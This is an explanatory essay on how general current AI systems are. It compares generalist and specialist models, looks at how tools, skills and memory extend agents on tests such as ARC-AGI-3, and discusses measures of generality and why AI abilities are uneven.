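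Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson" of the AI researcher Richard Sutton, that methods which use more computing tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. But they think that even if future developers need to know less about proteins to build a protein folder, it will still help to train it only on proteins. The results for o3 fit this view. o3 might well have improved further, as the NVIDIA models did, if OpenAI had given it the extra programming practice it gave o1-ioi. A specialist has an advantage over the model it came from, but loses that advantage if developers improve the general model and don't repeat the specialisation.

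General models have since won contests against people without such a repeat. At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a group of OpenAI models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. "We did not train any model specifically for the ICPC", said OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes a similar victory in July 2026 by a model comparable to GPT-5.6. The model ran in a small harness, software around it that let it spend more computing on each problem. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that it also won the contest's other division, for open-ended optimisation,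 where a person had beaten OpenAI the year before.

Calling these models "general" needs some qualification. Developers train them heavily on programming and mathematics, partly because a computer can check the answers. Such a model has had a specialist's training in those subjects, and its other training evidently didn't stop it from winning.

The same thing happened in mathematics. In 2024 DeepMind tested two purpose-built systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 out of 42 after people had translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. It was a general model with additional training in mathematical reasoning, so it falls between general and fine-tuned. OpenAI's entry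 also scored 35. In 2026 a large language model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). These systems did not have equal data or computing power, and the later ones benefited from a year or more of progress.

DeepMind built AlphaTensor in 2022 for one task, finding faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Its 2025 system, AlphaEvolve, used general Gemini models to propose changes to computer programs and kept the changes that scored well on an automatic test. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaTensor had improved on Strassen's method for 4-by-4 matrices only in a simpler arithmetic that uses just zeros and ones. AlphaEvolve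 needed a purpose-built search as well as general models, but people could apply that search to many other problems by changing the test.

### Two studies of doctors' questions, with opposite winners

Direct comparisons in medicine have produced conflicting results. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. In the study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all general models, outperformed UpToDate's specialised AI tool and OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. The study used 500 questions from existing tests, marked by AI models, and 100 real questions from doctors, with three physicians assessing each answer. Reviewers warned that both the general models and the AI markers might have seen the existing test questions during training.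 The real questions are better evidence because they avoid that problem.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. On accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer 24.7 percentage points more often than its rival's. The rivals, all with access to web search, were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the NYU study had also tested, and newer versions of that study's other two general models. But OpenEvidence supplied the main set of questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation.

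The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the real questions in the NYU study came from doctors using ChatGPT, while their own came from doctors using OpenEvidence. Each kind of system won on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. But OpenEvidence was also 14.1 points more accurate on questions from HealthBench, an independent collection, which is some evidence against this explanation.

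Both studies compared finished products without giving them equal data or computing. The products differ in their instructions, sources and layout as well as their training, and Feng and colleagues note that better instructions might have improved the general models' answers. The two studies show that specialised and general tools perform closely enough for the choice of questions and judges to affect which does better.

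### Proteins and weather

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The 2021 version compares the sequence with related ones from other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close in the folded protein. The network combines many such clues with what it has learned from known structures to predict the position of each atom.

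DeepMind's AlphaFold was far more accurate than its competitors, but they also specialised in proteins, so its success doesn't show that a general system with the same data and computing power would have done worse. The project's later history suggests that some breadth can help. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, and it predicted how small molecules attach to proteins more accurately than standard programs designed for that job.

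Weather forecasting has a similar history. DeepMind's GraphCast, a purpose-built network trained on about four decades of weather records, beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures in 2023. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, first trained on a wide range of weather and climate data. Copies fine-tuned for air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclones then outperformed the forecasts agencies were already using. These comparisons were again with forecasting systems that had different methods and computing budgets.

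These fields suit specialists for the reason the two-task example suggests. They have large, well-organised datasets, and training on novels or legal contracts probably does little to help a model predict an atom's position or forecast a storm. A language model also produces one token at a time, which is an awkward way to produce a global temperature map. Within each field, though, the related tasks had enough in common for a broader system to do well.

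### Letting a generalist call specialists

Someone who needs a protein's structure predicted and a report written about it can use both kinds of system, because a general model can run AlphaFold, read the result and write the report. The prediction is as good as the specialist's, provided the general model gives AlphaFold the right sequence and detects when the result looks wrong. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend a similar approach for science and medicine, in which people build the strongest specialists and engineer how they work together.

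Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task, rather than one agent with its own goals. A hospital might use one service to read scans, another to check prescriptions and a third to draft letters. If it needed something new, other services would develop and test a system for the job. The collection could keep taking on new kinds of work, although no single service would be general. Drexler thought such services would also be easier to control, because each would have a limited task and limited resources.

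The difficulty with using several specialists is coordinating them. Good methods exist for combining predictions of the same thing, such as tomorrow's rainfall, by giving more weight to the predictors that have been right before. These methods don't cover combining a scan reader with a prescription checker. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of Columbus, who had to divide his time between raising money at court, inspecting ships and testing the crew while planning his expedition. Each decision affected the others, so even if a specialist advised him on each task, someone still had to weigh their advice.

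The person or program that does that weighing needs to know something about every field involved. Fixed rules may be enough for routine work, since a hospital can decide that every prescription goes to the checker. In an unfamiliar situation, no one has written the rules, so the coordinator has to work out which specialists are relevant and whether any of them can be trusted there. Drexler's services can therefore replace a general agent where people have already divided up the work. The rest still needs a generalist, though it may be a modest one that consults excellent specialists.

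## Do tools and stored experience make an AI agent more general?

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To run AlphaFold or search a medical database, it needs a harness. This software shows the model its situation, carries out whatever command the model writes, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Harnesses in 2026 usually supply several of these:

- a computer on which the model can write and run programs
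- a connection to the internet
- files that survive when the conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once
- notes or logs from earlier work
- skills, which are written procedures for particular kinds of task, often with scripts attached

None of this changes the model's parameters, yet the agent as a whole can do much more.

### One chemistry problem, step by step

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to predict the properties of some chemical compounds from their names alone. It had a Linux computer with Python and an internet connection, but no chemistry software.

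1. The agent installed RDKit, a chemistry package, which failed to load because it clashed with another package.
2. It changed its approach and, on its eighth turn, installed Java.
3. It found and installed OPSIN, a free Java program that converts chemical names into structures.
4. On its eighteenth turn it ran OPSIN on the names and got structures from which it could predict the properties.

People had written the rules of chemical naming into the tool, OPSIN. The model recalled that such a program existed and needed Java, recognised that the first plan had failed, and still had to interpret the structures. The session transcript recorded what the agent had already tried. A new session would start without it, so the agent might take another 18 turns on the next compound. If the harness saved the note "install Java and OPSIN, then run it on the names", the next attempt could take three or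 four turns.

### What a plain computer adds

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a bare computer helps models with tasks other than programming. They gave seven models the same three tools, for running commands, editing files and finishing, and compared the results with the same models' direct answers. The table separates the weakest model, Qwen3-4B, from the other six, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is the change in percentage points from the original model's score without a computer.

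| Domain | Six stronger models, average | Six stronger models, lowest to highest | Qwen3-4B with a computer | Qwen3-4B with a computer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +8.2 | +4.2 to +15.5 | −13.5 | +7.3 |
| Physics | +5.1 | +1.7 to +7.6 | +2.7 | +7.4 |
| Chemistry | +4.3 | +0.5 to +14.4 | −7.1 | +6.9 |
| Biomedicine | −0.4 | −6.8 to +3.8 | −0.8 | +3.0 |
| Long documents | +2.0 | −0.7 to +6.2 | +1.9 | +9.0 |
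| Following instructions | +5.3 | −11.7 to +14.4 | −4.7 | +5.0 |

The paper describes the stronger models' gains as consistent across all domains, but four of their 36 results were losses. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 both did worse in biomedicine, where the models made the fewest attempts to use the computer. One task helps explain the gains in following instructions. It asked for three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The agent wrote a program that tried combinations of sentences and found 363 sets that met these requirements.

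For long documents, the main benefit was lower token use. Qwen3-Coder searched the files rather than reading everything, so it used about 13,000 tokens per question instead of 103,000, and its score hardly changed.

Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many turns as the stronger models and accomplished less. Cheng and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions about documents such as encyclopedia entries, fiction and news. They stored the documents as files on the computer, sometimes among irrelevant files. The model's mathematics score with the computer rose from 32.5 to 53.3. Training on the same kind of questions without a computer raised that score only to 33.1.

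This is much broader transfer than small models showed after training in a simulated shop or household. However, the agent took the mathematics test on the same kind of computer it had trained on, so much of the gain probably came from learning to use the computer. After training, it averaged seven turns per task instead of 24. Its mathematics score without the computer also rose, from 46.0 to 51.0, and computer skills can't explain that smaller gain.

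### Do written skills help on new tasks?

*SkillsBench* (2026) evaluates 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills suited to those tasks. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved by 4 to 26 percentage points. Short, focused skills worked better than exhaustive ones. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), which drew its skills from material that people made for other people, reports a similar rise, from 45.0% to 56.8%.

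In *SkillsBench*, agents received skills already matched to their tasks. An agent in an unfamiliar environment must find the right skill itself, and *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that skills help less in that case. Agents left useful skills unopened or retrieved skills that lacked the details they needed. Skills still helped on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test for agents that comes with no skills of its own. Finding skills in a large collection and adapting them raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate there from 57.7% to 65.5%.

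How much a skill helps also depends on the model using it, so a written procedure doesn't add the same competence to every agent. According to *Skill-Use* (2026), models often recognise the right skill but then depart from its procedure, and changing the harness can change which model performs best. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) cites a finding that, on 87% of tasks, at least one model gains nothing from a skill that other models also received.

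Agents can also write skills from their own experience. In *SkillAxe* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 69 skills while working through spreadsheet tasks, and an agent with those skills did far better than one without them. A revised library of 22 skills worked just as well. Writing skills from experience is closer to adaptation than using skills somebody else wrote, though all the tasks here involved spreadsheets.

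### Learning after release

Continual learning means a model keeps learning after its release. One way to do this without changing the model is to store notes and skills. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this approach with NetHack, a dungeon game that ends after one death and can last more than 10,000 actions. The harness wrote every observation, action and result to a log, which the agent could search with code.

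Each agent played five games in a row and kept its log throughout. Its scores were up to 2.2 times those of a similar agent without the log. The score estimates the chance that a person who had got that far would win. The best game scored 40.8%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result. But all five games started from the same random seed, the number that determines how the game generates its dungeon, so some of what the agent learned may apply only to that dungeon.

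A developer can also change the model's parameters after release. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third test in Chollet's ARC series, describes early success with test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the puzzles it is about to solve. In 2024 this method reached 53.5% on the private version of the original ARC puzzles. But the model was learning for a single test, while an assistant at work would have to accumulate skills for months.

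Storing experience as text and changing the agent's parameters both have disadvantages. If the guest in the unfamiliar kitchen forgot everything overnight, a note about the cups and the hob would still let her make coffee quickly on the third morning. A note would help less with her whisking, which improves mainly with practice. Changing the parameters is more like practice, because the agent doesn't have to find and reread anything. But further training can overwrite old skills, and a mistake is harder to remove from a network than from a file. Text records therefore provide some of the learning from experience that Vinyals found missing in May 2026, but they suit facts and procedures better than skills that are hard to put into words.

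### ARC-AGI-3, a test without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure how efficiently an agent learns in an unfamiliar environment. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

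The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent takes:

$$S = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2},\; 1.15\right)$$

- h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among the people who completed the level.
- a is the number of actions the agent took.

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, and an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by using fewer actions on the others. If it matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game and gets no further, it scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%. Thinking and running programs don't count as actions, so the test measures how much experience of the game the agent needs, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires, but not how much computing it uses.

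*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but that is not a typical person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

The best models scored below 1% in March. The table gives later results, and the three newest are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The GPT-5.6 Sol scores are for the public games, and the GPT-6 Astra scores are for games the foundation doesn't publish.

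| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from earlier turns. OpenAI found in July that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again each turn. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided that they are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3.

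A purpose-built harness can make an even larger difference. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything they had seen so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games and kept the better result, and because anyone designing a harness can study the public games. Fox and colleagues' searchable log, which contains nothing specific to these games, raised scores by an average of 18 points over agents that could already run code and write their own notes.

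Newer models depend less on such help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model reached 99.9% with its developer's general memory features and no harness designed for the games. In a similar run, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In programming contests, OpenAI's o3 overtook a specialised model without needing that model's hand-designed method.

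### One familiar environment, or a hidden narrowness?

An agent with a computer can approach a list of chemical names, a medieval history exercise and a maze with guards in the same way, by writing a program and checking what it does. If most environments allow this, an agent needs to be very good with code and text, and able to translate unfamiliar problems into them, but it doesn't need a separate skill for each environment. This would explain why training Qwen3-4B to look through files also helped it with mathematics, and why writing a game's rules as a program helped GPT-5.6 Sol so much.

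Alternatively, an agent with tools and stored experience may still be narrow, which would show wherever no tool or record fits. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work only in fields where the model already has enough knowledge and something can check its answers exactly. The paper's own games meet the second condition, because a predicted grid can be compared exactly with the next one. They may increasingly meet the first as well, if newer models have practised on many similar games. The paper suggests that developers' models had already seen many puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests, since Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours without being given it.

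Results from ordinary work also give some support to this view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two models in the title, which did so well on unfamiliar games, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Whether a tool shows that an agent can adapt depends on who made it. An agent that uses OPSIN relies on the work of chemists and programmers, and would be stuck if nobody had written such a program. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in Fox and colleagues' harness, the model wrote its own tools as it played. For the maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Those programs contained what the agent had learned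 about that game, so they are evidence of adaptation.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) provides a stricter test of this, because its agent had no internet connection to borrow from. The agent ran an open model on a single graphics processor and recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in its own files. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

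Agents can now learn a good deal in unfamiliar environments, at least when those are easy to turn into code. ARC-AGI-3 is easy to turn into code because it provides an exact grid, follows fixed rules, stays still while the agent thinks and can be restarted. A kitchen has none of these features, and the agent would also need cameras and hands to connect its programs to the food. A harness can extend an agent to any environment that a person or the agent itself can connect to code and test easily, which includes much of office work and programming but far less of cooking or nursing.

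## How uneven are the abilities of the most capable AI agents?

With the right harness, the best AI agents can now finish an unfamiliar computer game in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. Yet leading models sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. A total score hides this unevenness, because a difficult success and a simple one both add a point. To judge how general an agent is, researchers need to know which tasks it solves as well as how many.

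### Measuring generality apart from total ability

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of generality that is separate from capability. Under this measure, an agent is fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. An assistant that handles every simple request and no hard ones is therefore fully general, though not very capable.

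Suppose a test has 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. One agent solves all 50 tasks in the easier half and none of the others. Another solves five tasks at every level. Both score 50, but the second agent fails half of the easy tasks. It may be a specialist. If half the tasks at each level are about chess and half are about cooking, it might solve all the chess and none of the cooking. The measure picks up this pattern without anyone having to sort the tasks into subjects:

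$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh \qquad\qquad M = \int h\,\psi(h)\,dh \qquad\qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}$$

- h is the difficulty of a task, and ψ(h) is the share of tasks of that difficulty that the agent solves.
- Ψ is the agent's capability, the area under the curve of ψ.
- M grows when more of the agent's successes are on difficult tasks.
- S is the spread. It is zero if the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. Generality is 1/S.

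Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1, where 0 describes an agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty. The table counts each level as one unit of difficulty.

| Tasks the agent solves | Total | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the easier half | 50 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Five at every level | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All in the harder half | 50 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |
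| Nine at every level | 90 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The first agent has higher generality than the last, even though the last agent solves 45 of the 50 tasks that the first solves, plus 45 harder ones, and most people would call it broader. Generality therefore needs to be read alongside capability. The generality measure also can't distinguish a specialist from an agent that makes random mistakes on everything.

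Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters, whose difficulty depended on how much computing it takes to produce them. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series but failed simple ones that followed other patterns, and most of the people were more general. At recognising distorted pictures, people were more general and more capable than macaques and six neural networks. People and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest pictures, where guessing gives 50%, but none of the networks did. In a set of simple learning environments, however, basic learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

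Ten rats had to distinguish a new odour from up to 71 they had already smelled. Their generality was low, because most rats did about as well with many odours to remember as with few. In a maze test with 496 people, 13% did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance in the maze scores, yet some individuals were very general, so a person can be general on a test that shows no g factor.

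Capability and generality were positively correlated in ten of the paper's 13 analyses, though usually weakly, so more capable agents were not typically less general. These results provide little evidence about breadth in everyday life, because each test covered only one or a few kinds of problem and all the tests predate today's AI models.

### Do AI test scores share a common factor?

Other researchers have treated AI models like people taking a set of mental tests, and most have found a common factor in the scores. It explained 66% of the variance across 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), and 75% across ten tests and 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) instead reports three factors, for comprehension,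 language modelling and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. But these factors overlap, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a factor that explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The figure is this high partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, if children aged five to fifteen took tests of spelling and long jump, their scores would be closely correlated because older children are better at both. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor explained 77%.

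He also argues that the factor is weakening as developers specialise their models. It explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. This is weak evidence of a decline because each group is so small. With only seven models, a factor would explain 58% or more of the variance about one time in 20 even if the scores were randomly shuffled.

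Krakauer's claim that AI abilities trade off against one another is weaker still. He based this claim on an average correlation of −0.24 among the scores that remained after he subtracted the common factor. But the five tests have almost equal weight in the factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

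Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests and finds that the main component explains only about half of the variance in scores. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, distinguishes models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this as a description of Anthropic's Claude models.

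These percentages don't measure how broad any one model's abilities are, just as the g factor doesn't measure this for any one animal. If no model can fold a shirt, adding a shirt-folding test doesn't change the factor, because every model gets the same score. The factor also depends on which models are sampled. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that adding several copies of one odd specialist to a sample can change the factor dramatically, and AI systems are easy to copy.

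### What the best models could do in late 2026

Four tests give an idea of how a leading model's abilities vary:

- **FrontierMath** consists of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares scores on it with forecasts.
- **The Remote Labor Index**, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The latest scores are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).
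- **Humanity's First Exam** has 544 questions that most people can answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on it.
- **TASTE**, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), asks a model to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It has 92 pairs, with experts' judgements as the answers.

| Test | Best AI results | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
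| FrontierMath | 94% in September 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025 |
| Humanity's First Exam, single try | 96% to 98% (top five models) | – |
| Humanity's First Exam, right consistently | 80.5% to 92.4% (top five models) | – |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 2.5% in October 2025 |
| TASTE | 60% | 50% by guessing; people, an estimated 77% |

These percentages don't share a scale, so scores of 94% on FrontierMath and 41% on freelance work don't mean that AI is twice as good at mathematics as at freelance work. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small step in a test score can be a large step in capability, or the reverse. The contrast with people is sharper than these scores show, because most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath.

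A single model's abilities can also be very uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 but only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on that index at 41.3%, but its work still fell short of the professional's on more than half of the projects.

Humanity's First Exam tests whether a model is reliable. An agent that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has only an 89% chance of getting four right in a row. Kelly and colleagues therefore wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and asked each question repeatedly. Given four attempts, the top five models solved every group, but they solved only 85.8% of them consistently on average. Across all 18 models, the share of groups solved at least once exceeded the share solved consistently by 8 to 80 percentage points.

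The exam can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in mid-2026 and kept only those where a failure would look absurd. Results on easy questions depend heavily on which ones the testers choose. Scores are much lower on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. Accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and all eight models failed 16% of the questions.

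The TASTE result also rests on only 92 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These scores show no sign of the rapid improvement seen in mathematics, though they don't establish that models have got worse at judging research.

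### Why are the strengths where they are?

The simplest explanation is that models are good at what their developers train them to do. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The small language models that gained 41 points in their training environment but only about three elsewhere also support this view.

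Epoch AI suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual task that no model has practised follow general capability. TASTE comes close to being such a task, and the newer models' failure to improve on it fits the contingent world. But 92 pairs are too few to settle the matter, and outsiders can't be sure what a model has practised because developers don't publish their full training data. This also makes it hard to refute a claim that any given weakness comes from missing training.

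Another explanation is that developers can train a model most effectively where a computer can check its work, as in mathematics and programming. No program can check whether a research proposal will be worthwhile, and people also disagree with the experts' choices about a quarter of the time. This explains the difference between FrontierMath and TASTE well. It doesn't explain the result on counting mugs, because the number of mugs in a picture is as easy to check as the answer to a sum. Progress also doesn't require automatic checking. People judge the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the best score still rose to more than 16 times its original level in about a year.

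The mug example suggests that the problem is perception. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual questions, and extra reasoning helped far less on those than on text. This would be expected if the model had missed a detail in the picture, because more reasoning doesn't recover a missed detail. Perception can't explain the results on TASTE, though, because TASTE consists of written proposals. The top five models also solved every group in Humanity's First Exam at least once, so they can see what matters on those questions some of the time. The HumanSightBench questions that all eight models failed are more likely to reveal real blind spots.

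Each explanation therefore fits only some of the weaknesses, and some weaknesses may be easier to fix than others. Counting objects is easy to check, so developers could generate huge numbers of practice questions if they thought it worthwhile. Judgments about research are harder to check, so agents may be slower to improve at making them.

### The case against ranking minds on one line

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that minds shouldn't all be placed on one line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. Any single score depends on which tasks are counted and how each is weighted, so one reasonable set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable set might give a very different number. Using people as the standard doesn't solve this, because people have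 blind spots too. We have little working memory, can't detect electrical fields in water, and would fail at nearly everything in interstellar space.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI's is stranger than either. Their main example is image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier name the wrong object. In a 2019 experiment, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to real patterns in the data that people can't see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the classifiers' mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people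 lack general intelligence.

If they are right, AI may never go through a stage of being humanlike overall. The philosopher Susan Schneider has warned that anyone who waits for that stage before expecting superhuman abilities could be caught off guard.

The argument is more convincing for comparing AI with people than for comparing AI models with one another. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. But across AI models, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 tests, and 0.68 even between tests from different categories, although comparing models released years apart inflates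 such figures. The choice of weights also doesn't change which of two models ranks higher when one is at least as good as the other at everything.

Scoring an agent on both capability and generality avoids having to weight the subjects, but it still requires a scale of difficulty. If testers measure difficulty by how many people fail a task, a model that solves most of FrontierMath but sometimes miscounts mugs resembles the agent that solved nine tasks at every level, with a rescaled generality near zero. If they measured it by how many AI models fail, the same model would probably look more general.

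Strange errors also make an agent harder to rely on in practice, which the comparison with optical illusions leaves out. If a fully general agent in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' sense solves a task, it will also solve every easier one, so its users know what they can safely leave to it. When an uneven agent writes a brilliant proof, its users still can't assume that it will copy figures correctly from a chart.

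### Are the gaps closing?

Some gaps are closing very quickly. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Weaker areas have improved too. Todd suggests measuring progress from low scores in doublings, so that going from 2% to 4% counts as much as going from 10% to 20%. The best result on the Remote Labor Index doubled four times in 13 months. Anthropic also reports improvements in vision and substantial progress on robotics tests.

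This is good evidence that many weaknesses are temporary, but the pace of improvement may depend on continued spending. If Epoch AI's contingent world is the real one, developers have to pay for each improvement separately, and the weaknesses they have no reason to fix will remain.

Tests can understate or overstate progress. Testers look for questions that current models fail, so the latest test will nearly always reveal a weakness, even if weaknesses are becoming rarer. Developers can also train for a test once it becomes well known, so a rising score may overstate how much a model has improved at similar tasks. A fairer measure would use a random sample of the tasks people need done, keep the tasks private, and give the same set to new models each year. Of these four tests, the Remote Labor Index comes closest because it starts from work that somebody paid for.

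## What limits does a varied world set on general intelligence?

Better training may soon stop AI models from miscounting mugs. Other limits would remain however much developers spent, because they come from the world in which an agent acts. An agent can't plan well in an environment it knows nothing about, and some problems take more calculation than any computer could do. In 2017 Chollet argued that such limits also rule out an intelligence explosion, a rapid loop in which AI designs ever better AI. Nobody could test that claim then, but AI now does enough AI research that people can start measuring the results.

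### An agent with many goals must contain a world model

A robot could carry out a few tasks in one kitchen by memorising a routine for each. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent needs much more than memorised routines as its goals become longer and more varied. The agent in the proof acts in an environment with a finite number of states. It always sees the current state completely and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that a given action in one state leads to another never changes. Its goals consist of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger.

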